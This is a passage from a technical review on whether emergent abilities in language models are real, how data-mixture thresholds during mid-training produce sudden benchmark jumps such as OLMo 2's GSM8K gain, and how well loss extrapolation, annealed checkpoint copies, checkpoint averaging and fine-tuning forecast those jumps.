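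"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and whether the option the model rates most probable is correct. All-or-nothing scoring also produced jumps in image models. The paper limits its conclusion to some of the reported jumps and states that language models may have real emergent abilities.

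### Bends that survive a change of metric

One objection is that a lenient metric can measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that a few tasks in Wei and colleagues' data, such as modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, showed jumps even with partial credit.

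In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and GSM8K, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the probability of the correct option began to rise at the same threshold, so the pattern didn't come from counting only the top choice. They did not repeat this check for GSM8K. Once the models passed the threshold, their scores rose gradually rather than leaping to a high level. Among the OLMo 2 models, only the 1B was still close to guessing on MMLU before mid-training, so only it could have passed such a threshold during that stage.

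Training on the task can move the threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took intermediate checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on questions like those in each test. They described the scores with

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

where loss is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast the score then rises. Fine-tuning raised E, so that weaker models began to improve, and more data raised it further. Task data can therefore partly make up for a smaller or less trained model. Mid-training on similar data could lift a score off the floor in the same way, even if the loss on ordinary text hardly changes.

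Evidence from large numbers of models suggests that capability changes gradually with size. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of public models (1,186 and 4,569 models) and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But if each model family has its threshold at a different size, averaging across families would hide the thresholds.

### How much mathematics did OLMo 2 need?

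Walsh and colleagues' microanneals are the closest thing to a dose-response curve for OLMo 2. Several used the same set of about 200 million mathematics tokens, mostly synthetic problems, and varied the number of copies and the amount of web text.

| Copies | Mathematics tokens | Share of mixture | GSM8K subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 28.5 |
| One | 0.2 billion | 35% | 63.5 |
| One, more web text | 0.2 billion | 12% | 61.0 |
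| Two | 0.4 billion | 51% | 66.0 |
| Four | 0.8 billion | 51% | 65.0 |

The four annealed models scored within ten questions of one another on a 200-question test. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the results are consistent with no further gain after the first copy. The 12% mixture, which Walsh and colleagues label 10/90, contained the same mathematics spread through three times as much text. It shows that diluting the mathematics did little harm, but it doesn't test the effect of using less mathematics.

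Walsh and colleagues did not run a microanneal with less of this material, so a threshold could lie anywhere between zero and 200 million tokens. The score might rise steadily over that range, reach its ceiling after 20 million tokens, or stay at 28.5 until the model has seen some critical amount.

In their longer runs, the GSM8K training questions in two of the filtered-web mixtures brought no clear gain, perhaps because they came to only about 1.5 million tokens and were too few or too diluted. The same mixtures were also about 3% OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. That is about 1.5 billion tokens, over seven times as much mathematics as in the smallest microanneal, but it had no visible effect on GSM8K either, so the kind of mathematics clearly mattered more than the number of tokens. The web mixture that did raise the score was about 26% mathematical text. The useful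 share of ordinary mathematical text therefore seems to lie somewhere between 3% and 26%, although the 26% also came partly from other collections.

Five more annealing runs from the same checkpoint could fill the gap, using 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 million tokens of the original mathematics. Adding web text would keep every run at 576 million tokens and the learning rate schedule unchanged. Together, the runs would use about 2% as many tokens as Walsh and colleagues' 19 microanneals. Testing on all 1,319 GSM8K questions would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points or less.

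### When more data stops helping

In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) varied the amount of each kind of data more systematically, in mid-training runs of about 1.5 billion tokens on Qwen3-8B-Base. They divided part of the text among five kinds of puzzle with invented rules, including ciphers and made-up arithmetic operations. They tried 30 divisions and trained five models on each. For every kind of puzzle, scores were highest at a moderate share, between 10% and 40%. The fitted peaks ranged from 10% for ciphers to 35% for constraint puzzles.

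The largest difference in accuracy was between including no puzzles of a given kind and including some. On puzzles with made-up operations, the model scored 33.2% after training on a mixture without any of them and 77.2% after training on a mixture with equal shares of each kind. But the original model had scored 60.4%, so 27 of the 44 points were damage from training on other material and only 17 were improvement. A developer who compared only the two mixtures would greatly overestimate how much the model had learned from the puzzles. A control run with educational web text in place of the puzzles suggests that part of the damage comes from any large shift in the training text. The damage was also temporary. After fine-tuning, the model trained without these puzzles scored 94.0%, compared with 88.8% for one that had skipped mid-training.

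The shares of the different kinds of data have to add up to 100%, so raising one lowers another. Xu and Zheng therefore don't attribute the curves to one kind of data alone.

### Facts that need a minimum share

The strongest evidence for a real threshold in the amount of data comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with five facts such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them with web text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

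Longer training barely helped. With a 20% share, the smaller model still scored near zero after 512 billion tokens, when each biography had come up about 3,000 times. The threshold also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

Gu and colleagues explain it by the model's limited capacity, which they compare to packing a knapsack. A model can store only so much information, and it reaches the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per bit. Let r be the share of biographies in the text and p the frequency of each fact within them. One more bit spent on the biographies reduces the overall loss by r × p. One more bit spent on web text reduces it by (1 − r) × g(M), where g(M) is the benefit to the web loss of adding a bit to a model that has already stored M bits about the web. Storing the facts pays off only if

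r × p > (1 − r) × g(M)

Below this point, every bit of capacity is more useful for web text, so the best model stores none of the biographies. The facts are all equally frequent, so they become worth storing at the same point, which makes the change abrupt.

A larger model has already stored the most useful web patterns, so g(M) is smaller and the threshold is lower. If the web loss follows a power law in model size with exponent α, the critical frequency of a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α + 1), where M now stands for the model's total capacity. Gu and colleagues predicted from the web loss that α + 1 would be 1.28, and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

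The theory predicts, counterintuitively, that throwing data away can help, and experiments confirmed this. Keeping 56% of the biographies, with their total share of the text unchanged, raised accuracy to 39.8%. With 62.5% kept, each biography was too rare, and accuracy fell back to almost zero.

In another experiment, closer to mid-training, they continued training a partly trained 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was 10% Wikipedia biographies. Adding short versions of the facts while keeping that share at 10% made each fact about three times as frequent, and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

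Mid-training also increases the share of the training data that comes from small sources such as TinyMATH. If a source can reach the threshold for learning a skill in mid-training but not in pretraining, spreading it through pretraining could waste it. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for calculating the slope of a line through two points, so the effect isn't confined to facts.

OLMo 2's GSM8K gain probably didn't depend on this kind of threshold. Its 7B model has far more capacity than the small models in these experiments, and a method for solving word problems should take less storage than hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts. The microanneals also worked about as well with 12% mathematics as with 35%. The theory describes a fully trained model, while a short anneal stops long before the model has made the best use of its capacity. Gu and colleagues add that real sources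 contain many facts and skills with different thresholds, which would blur the overall transition.

### When chance decides

Near a threshold, identical recipes can give very different results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model to random values. They then trained the model on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time.

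With 5% practice questions, most models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the models split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Their losses split the same way. Above 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or higher. Each model had either learned the format or not, but more data made learning it more likely. A researcher who trained only one model per mixture could, by chance, see the jump at 10% or only at 20%.

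The random layers make this experiment unlike ordinary mid-training, which starts with an intact model. OLMo 2 7B's three mid-training runs ended with almost equal mathematics scores and showed no sign of such a split.

### Small steps under a smooth curve

A smooth average can also consist of many sudden changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens of held-out text. The loss on a token typically stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then leveled off. In the problem about Lena's hut, for instance, the final "92" might remain hard to predict until the model can do the subtraction. They fitted each token's loss at step t with an S-shaped curve:

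loss(t) = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), τ is the midpoint of the drop, and λ is its steepness. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, with many early and progressively fewer later. Their sum reproduced the smooth curve of the overall loss. The same was true when Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data or the model size instead of following one training run.

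Fitting one S-shaped curve to a noisy record simplifies it and tends to pick out a single main step. The order of the steps is still informative. On average, the model first learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages, then those from mathematics, and finally those from reasoning, questions with answers, and code. This may be partly because rare tokens take longer to learn.

The late group is much like what developers add in mid-training. Many of these drops may not yet have happened in a pretrained model, and a concentrated supply of the right text could make them happen close together. Scores on a test that depends on those tokens would then rise quickly while the average loss hardly moved. Wang and colleagues didn't test this on benchmarks, but they showed that timing matters. At step 2,000 of another run, they shifted the mixture toward samples with many tokens whose loss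 was due to drop over the next 1,800 steps, and the validation loss fell 11% faster.

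## Why do earlier checkpoints fail to predict the jump, and what predicts it?

A curve drawn through a model's earlier checkpoints predicts what would happen if training went on unchanged, but mid-training changes both the data and the learning rate. The best forecast comes from a short mid-training run on a copy of an earlier checkpoint, which developers can do only once they have chosen the data.

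### A forecast for OLMo 2 7B

Suppose that a forecaster had OLMo 2 7B's pretraining checkpoints and wanted to predict its scores 50 billion tokens later. The usual method has two steps. The first is to fit a curve to the loss, commonly

L(D) = E + B·D^(−β)

Here D is the number of training tokens so far, E is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and B and β determine how the rest shrinks as D grows. The second step converts the predicted loss into a score, using the relationship between loss and score at earlier checkpoints.

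Training on another 50 billion tokens after 4 trillion increases the total by 1.25%. The reducible part of the loss, L − E, is then multiplied by 1.0125^(−β), which reduces it by 0.37% if β is 0.3 and by only 1.2% even if β is 1. With a reducible loss of 0.5 and a β of 0.3, the loss would fall by about 0.002, roughly the effect of raising the probability of the correct next token from 0.500 to 0.501. The second step would turn this into almost no change in score.

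Extrapolating the GSM8K score directly gives much the same answer. Even if the score had been rising by 10 points with every doubling of the data, a 1.25% increase is only about a fiftieth of a doubling and would add about 0.2 points. The model gained 43 points, which at that rate would have taken about 80 trillion tokens.

There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic, but the forecast depends on three assumptions:

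1. The data mixture stays the same.
2. The learning rate follows a path that the fitted curve takes into account.
3. A given loss always corresponds to the same score.

Mid-training breaks all three. The effect of the mixture is the easiest to see. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) describes the loss on a chosen kind of text with power laws whose constants depend on each source's share of the training data. A new mixture therefore needs a new curve, and none of the pretraining checkpoints lie on it.

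Even the training loss isn't comparable before and after the switch, because it is computed on different text. If synthetic solutions are easier to predict than web pages, the loss could drop immediately, before the model has learned anything from them.

### What a high learning rate hides

The second assumption fails because the loss at a checkpoint depends on the current learning rate as well as on what the model has learned. The comparison of four peak learning rates by Walsh and colleagues, described earlier, shows how misleading this can be. (They also tried a fifth rate, 30 × 10⁻⁴, but the loss spiked during warmup and they abandoned the run.)

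Runs with higher learning rates had lower losses at first, but runs with lower rates later overtook them. The run at 3 × 10⁻⁴ overtook the one at 6 × 10⁻⁴ only well after 200 billion tokens. A forecaster comparing these two runs at 100 billion tokens would therefore have preferred the higher rate, but at 300 billion would probably have preferred the lower.

Annealing nearly equalized the losses, so both would have been wrong to expect much difference. The run with the lowest peak rate even ended slightly behind the others. The table shows average scores on nine multiple-choice tests after annealing, with the length of each stage in the column headings.

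| Peak learning rate | 300 billion, then 50 billion | 300 billion, then 100 billion | 2 trillion, then 100 billion selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 62.5 | not run | 73.8 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 63.9 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 64.1 | 64.5 | not run |
| 12 × 10⁻⁴ | 63.6 | 64.2 | not run |

After 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and an anneal on selected data, the two remaining settings scored 0.1 points apart. On GSM8K, the higher rate did 2.8 points better, but Walsh and colleagues say this needs more study.

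A forecaster also needs to know how the learning rate will change, but developers sometimes revise the planned schedule, as they did when they cut OLMo 2 7B's short. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues stretched the second half of the smaller model's schedule to cover 5.93 trillion tokens and cut the larger model's schedule short at 5.5 trillion.

This is the easiest of the three assumptions to repair if the path is known. Tissue and colleagues' formula already includes a term for annealing. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) builds on it with a law that has one term for progress over training steps and another for the effect of the schedule, because a power law in steps alone can't describe the drop in loss during annealing. But a formula for the loss does little to predict test scores if the data changes too.

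### The same loss with different scores

Two models can predict ordinary text equally well and still differ on a test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on general text, Lₓ, with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_y, and found that the two usually follow

L_y ≈ K·(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

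where Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the whole curve. Changing the model's size, its learning rate or its schedule left the curve where it was, and even a very different architecture moved it only slightly.

The next table compares three models with the same Llama architecture and 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, and the Pile combines many kinds of sources (here without copyrighted material). The first loss column shows the average over five collections of general text, and the second shows the average over five tests, including MMLU.

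| Training data | General text | Test answers | MMLU answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 are equally good at predicting general text, but the C4 model has a much higher loss on test answers. The Pile model is the best of the three on general text but still does worse than the FineWeb-Edu model on the tests. Most of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from MMLU. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday situations, so a forecaster can't correct for the training data with the same adjustment for every test.

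These results suggest that lowering the learning rate moves a model along its existing curve, while new data can move it to another. That fits OLMo 2, where annealing on the pretraining mixture improved multiple-choice scores but left GSM8K scores unchanged. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained small models from the start on different datasets and measured losses instead of accuracies. They did not test changing the data near the end of training.

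Snell and colleagues found a similar shift in accuracy when they compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differ only in their training data. The second series began to score above chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, at a higher loss on C4 than the first. A forecast based on the first series would therefore have predicted the second series' improvement later than it happened.

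*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research with small models, says the link between loss and ability holds as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. Mid-training changes the data, so the link need not hold.

### Forecast errors before mid-training

Forecasts of test scores can be poor even when no change of data is planned. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing results and found that scores, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

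*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. Such a law could be accurate for one training recipe and still fail to predict the effect of mid-training, because mid-training adds little compute.

Forecasts from much smaller training runs have sometimes been accurate. Meta predicted the ARC-Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and the prediction was only slightly too low. Meta first related compute to the loss on correct answers, then related that loss to accuracy. The second step also used Llama 2 models, which had different training data, so a difference in data doesn't always make a forecast inaccurate. But very large models score close to the maximum on ARC-Challenge, which limits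 how far off the forecast could be.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured forecast errors for Olmo 3 7B by fitting curves to its first 80,000 pretraining steps and predicting its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. One forecast used loss on web text, and another used the number of steps as a stand-in for compute.

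The third forecast measured how well the candidate model predicted each token of solutions written by a stronger model. A model that can't solve the problem about Lena's hut may still predict "8" after "2,400 / 300 =", and this partial success can show up long before the test score rises. Patel and colleagues combined 10 statistics about these predictions, such as whether the right token was among the model's top five, with 8 ways of weighting the tokens. They chose one of the resulting 80 measures for each test, using only early checkpoints. The table gives the errors in points.

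| Test | From loss | From steps | From written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.4 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.1 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| WinoGrande | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 8.6 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of ten tests | 5.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

For comparison, mid-training raised Olmo 3 7B's MMLU score by 4.6 points, so a forecast from loss or steps could be off by about as much as mid-training adds. The forecast from written solutions was much more accurate on average, but it beat both of the others on only five of the ten tests. All ten are multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests, so the results don't include a forecast error for GSM8K, where the jump is largest.

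Average loss is a problem partly because it doesn't show which tokens the model has learned to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses a neural network to predict test accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were 44% better than forecasts that fit an S-shaped curve to the average loss.

The loss itself can also be uncertain. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a loss forecast for one of the Marin project's large runs, recorded before the results came in. The researchers based the forecast on 77 checkpoints from four smaller runs and five early measurements from the large one. Its average error over the next 14 measurements was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's own formula.

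The run crashed in September 2026. The last of those measurements came when the run was 14.6% complete and its loss was 2.25. The researchers had predicted a final loss of 2.03, with a 90% interval from 1.85 to 2.46. The upper end of that interval is higher than the loss the run had already reached.

None of these studies measures how accurately ordinary pretraining checkpoints predict scores after mid-training, and there seem to be no published figures for this. The available forecast errors come from easier conditions, so they probably understate the error in predicting the jump.

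### Annealing a copy of an earlier checkpoint

The most direct way to predict the jump is to run the end of training early on a copy of the model. Developers copy an earlier checkpoint, train the copy on the final mixture while lowering its learning rate to zero, and test it. Pretraining continues from the original checkpoint. The copy's results reflect the changes in both data and learning rate, and because developers test it directly, they don't need to convert a loss into a score.

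The copy still lacks the rest of pretraining. Developers can estimate the effect of that remaining training by annealing copies of several checkpoints and extrapolating from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar series of annealed checkpoints to study later training. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate, took checkpoints every 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and annealed each over 5 billion tokens before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Annealing the checkpoints first keeps noise from the high learning rate out of the comparison.

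Meta tested new data sets by annealing a half-trained Llama 3 8B model. Meta lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% from the new source and 70% from the usual mixture. This measures what one source adds, but Meta would have had to anneal on the final mixture to forecast the final scores.

The development of Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how accurate a full rehearsal can be. Ettinger and colleagues designed the mid-training mixture while pretraining was still running, so they tested candidate mixtures on earlier checkpoints. They report two sets of scores for the final mixture. If both came from the 7-billion-parameter model, as seems likely from the numbers, they can be compared with that model's scores after its actual mid-training.

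| Composite score | Before mid-training | Rehearsals on earlier checkpoints | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 57.1 and 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Code | 19.8 | 27.7 and 31.2 | 31.9 |

The rehearsal scores were less than 3 points too low in mathematics, where mid-training added 36 points, and between 0.7 and 4.2 points too low in code. One would expect low scores from checkpoints with less pretraining. The team ran the rehearsals to choose data and did not present them as forecasts, but they came far closer than extrapolating the pretraining scores would have.

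The main drawback is the extra compute. Annealing a copy of OLMo 2 7B on 50 billion tokens after every half trillion tokens of pretraining would take seven runs before the final one, adding nearly 9% to pretraining compute. Ettinger and colleagues say that annealing at regular intervals is feasible for a 7-billion-parameter model but takes a prohibitive amount of compute at 32 billion.

Shorter annealing runs use less compute but may underestimate the final scores. In the comparison of peak learning rates, annealing over 100 billion tokens instead of 50 billion raised the average score by another 0.4 to 0.7 points with the same kind of data.

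### Averaging checkpoints

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the team tracked progress with a method that takes less compute because it needs no extra training. At regular intervals, they averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart and tested the averaged model.

The one-weight model from earlier shows why averaging works, since its excess loss is proportional to the weight's variance V. Averaging n checkpoints with independent errors reduces the variance to V/n, so averaging four removes up to three quarters of the excess loss. Lowering the learning rate to zero can remove nearly all of it.

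Averaging also sets the model back slightly, because the older checkpoints have had less training. With four checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the average is about 1,500 steps behind the newest. For Olmo 3 32B, that is about 12 billion tokens, a negligible part of 5.5 trillion.

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance, compares checkpoint averaging with real annealing. The researchers trained a model with 13 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens, then split training into two branches of 250 billion tokens each. One branch kept a constant learning rate and the other annealed it. Early on, averages of checkpoints from the constant-rate branch scored clearly higher than the annealed model, but later the two were comparable.

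In the same study, averaging checkpoints raised the HumanEval score of a 13-billion-parameter model from 31.1 to 36.6 and that of a 100-billion-parameter model from 54.3 to 61.6. The models could thus already write these programs, but the high learning rate had masked this ability. The best spacing between checkpoints was about 8 billion tokens for the smaller model and 80 billion for the larger.

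Theory supports the comparison with annealing. *WSM* (2025) shows how to convert a schedule for lowering the learning rate into an approximately equivalent set of weights for averaging checkpoints. But *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) finds that replacing the schedule entirely with averaging gave consistently worse results than annealing on AlgoPerf, a suite of varied training tasks. This gap matters less for forecasting, because a forecast can be useful even if it is a little low.

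The greater limitation is that averaging adds no new data. At best, an average of OLMo 2 7B's last pretraining checkpoints would have predicted the effect of annealing on the pretraining mixture. An averaged checkpoint can therefore predict a multiple-choice score well but miss the 43-point jump on GSM8K.

### Fine-tuning early checkpoints

As described earlier, fine-tuning on a task allows weaker checkpoints to score above chance. Snell and colleagues used this to predict when a model will begin to do so without fine-tuning. Their method has three steps:

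1. Fine-tune weak checkpoints on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount D, estimate the pretraining loss E(D) at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

The curve is

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

with k, α and C fitted to the results. Extending the curve to a handful of examples gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

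Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA checkpoints, then checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later checkpoints to find how far ahead the method worked. It could predict success on MMLU for models trained with 4.3 times as much compute, and on GSM8K for models trained with 3.9 times as much. The figure was 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA and 2.3 times for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment.

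An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 and APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that scores would begin to rise at a loss 0.15 below that model's. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters (probably between 250 and 500 billion), more than four times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model has.

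Nobody can check this prediction, because it is about a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data, and Meta didn't train one. Llama 2's data reportedly wasn't optimized for code, so adding a large amount of code in mid-training might have raised APPS scores at a much smaller model size. The prediction could not account for that.

The method would also have been more useful for the 1B OLMo 2 model than for the 7B. Before mid-training, the 1B model scored 3.3 on GSM8K, hardly better than the 2.6 Snell and colleagues got by always giving the most common answer in the training set. Fine-tuning it could have shown in advance that its score was about to rise. The 7B model already scored 24.1, so it had passed the point that the method predicts.

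The method predicts when scores start to rise, but not how high they will go. The fine-tuned checkpoint's score may be a better guide to that, because fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems resembles mid-training. But mid-training covers many subjects at once, and Snell and colleagues note that fine-tuning on many tasks often fails to improve general ability. They also leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change in the model or only brings out an ability it already has.

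### When the data come after the forecast

All these methods have trouble predicting the effect of data that developers haven't chosen yet. Ettinger and colleagues' first candidate mixture for Olmo 3 scored 47.4 in mathematics, and the fifth scored 57.1 after the same number of tokens, so a perfect forecast for the first would have been about 10 points too low for the fifth. Their two lopsided mixtures scored 27.5 and 60.8, so the choice of data can matter more than anything a forecaster could measure in the checkpoint.

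Much of the data didn't exist when pretraining began. The team had newly synthesized four of the five mathematics sources in the final mixture. A forecaster would have had to predict which sources the team would create and how well they would work.

A previous model's jump is also a poor guide. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) introduced How2Bench, a test in which models write instructions for practical tasks and another model checks them for serious mistakes. The test appeared after OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so neither team could have chosen data with it in mind. OLMo 2 32B rose slowly from 1.8 to 17.7 during pretraining, then to 35.5 after mid-training. Olmo 3 32B's jump in mid-training was less than half as large, from 31.0 to 38.3. In code, Olmo 3 had the larger jump, with the 7B model gaining 12 points compared with 3 for OLMo 2 7B.

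Developers who have the data sources can predict some of the effect of mixing them. For Olmo 3's pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts the loss on test answers from the share of each source. In one experiment, the mixture chosen with this formula lowered the loss for 1-billion-parameter models on 41 of 54 tasks. But when the team used the resulting proportions of web topics in mid-training, they found no improvement over the natural proportions, so predictions from one stage of training may not apply to another.

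Before the developers choose the data, a forecaster can at most anneal copies of the model on several plausible mixtures and report the range of scores. New data can still produce a score outside that range. Compute alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to re-test a model for dangerous abilities. OLMo 2 7B's GSM8K score nearly tripled with less than 4% more training, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can also shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.
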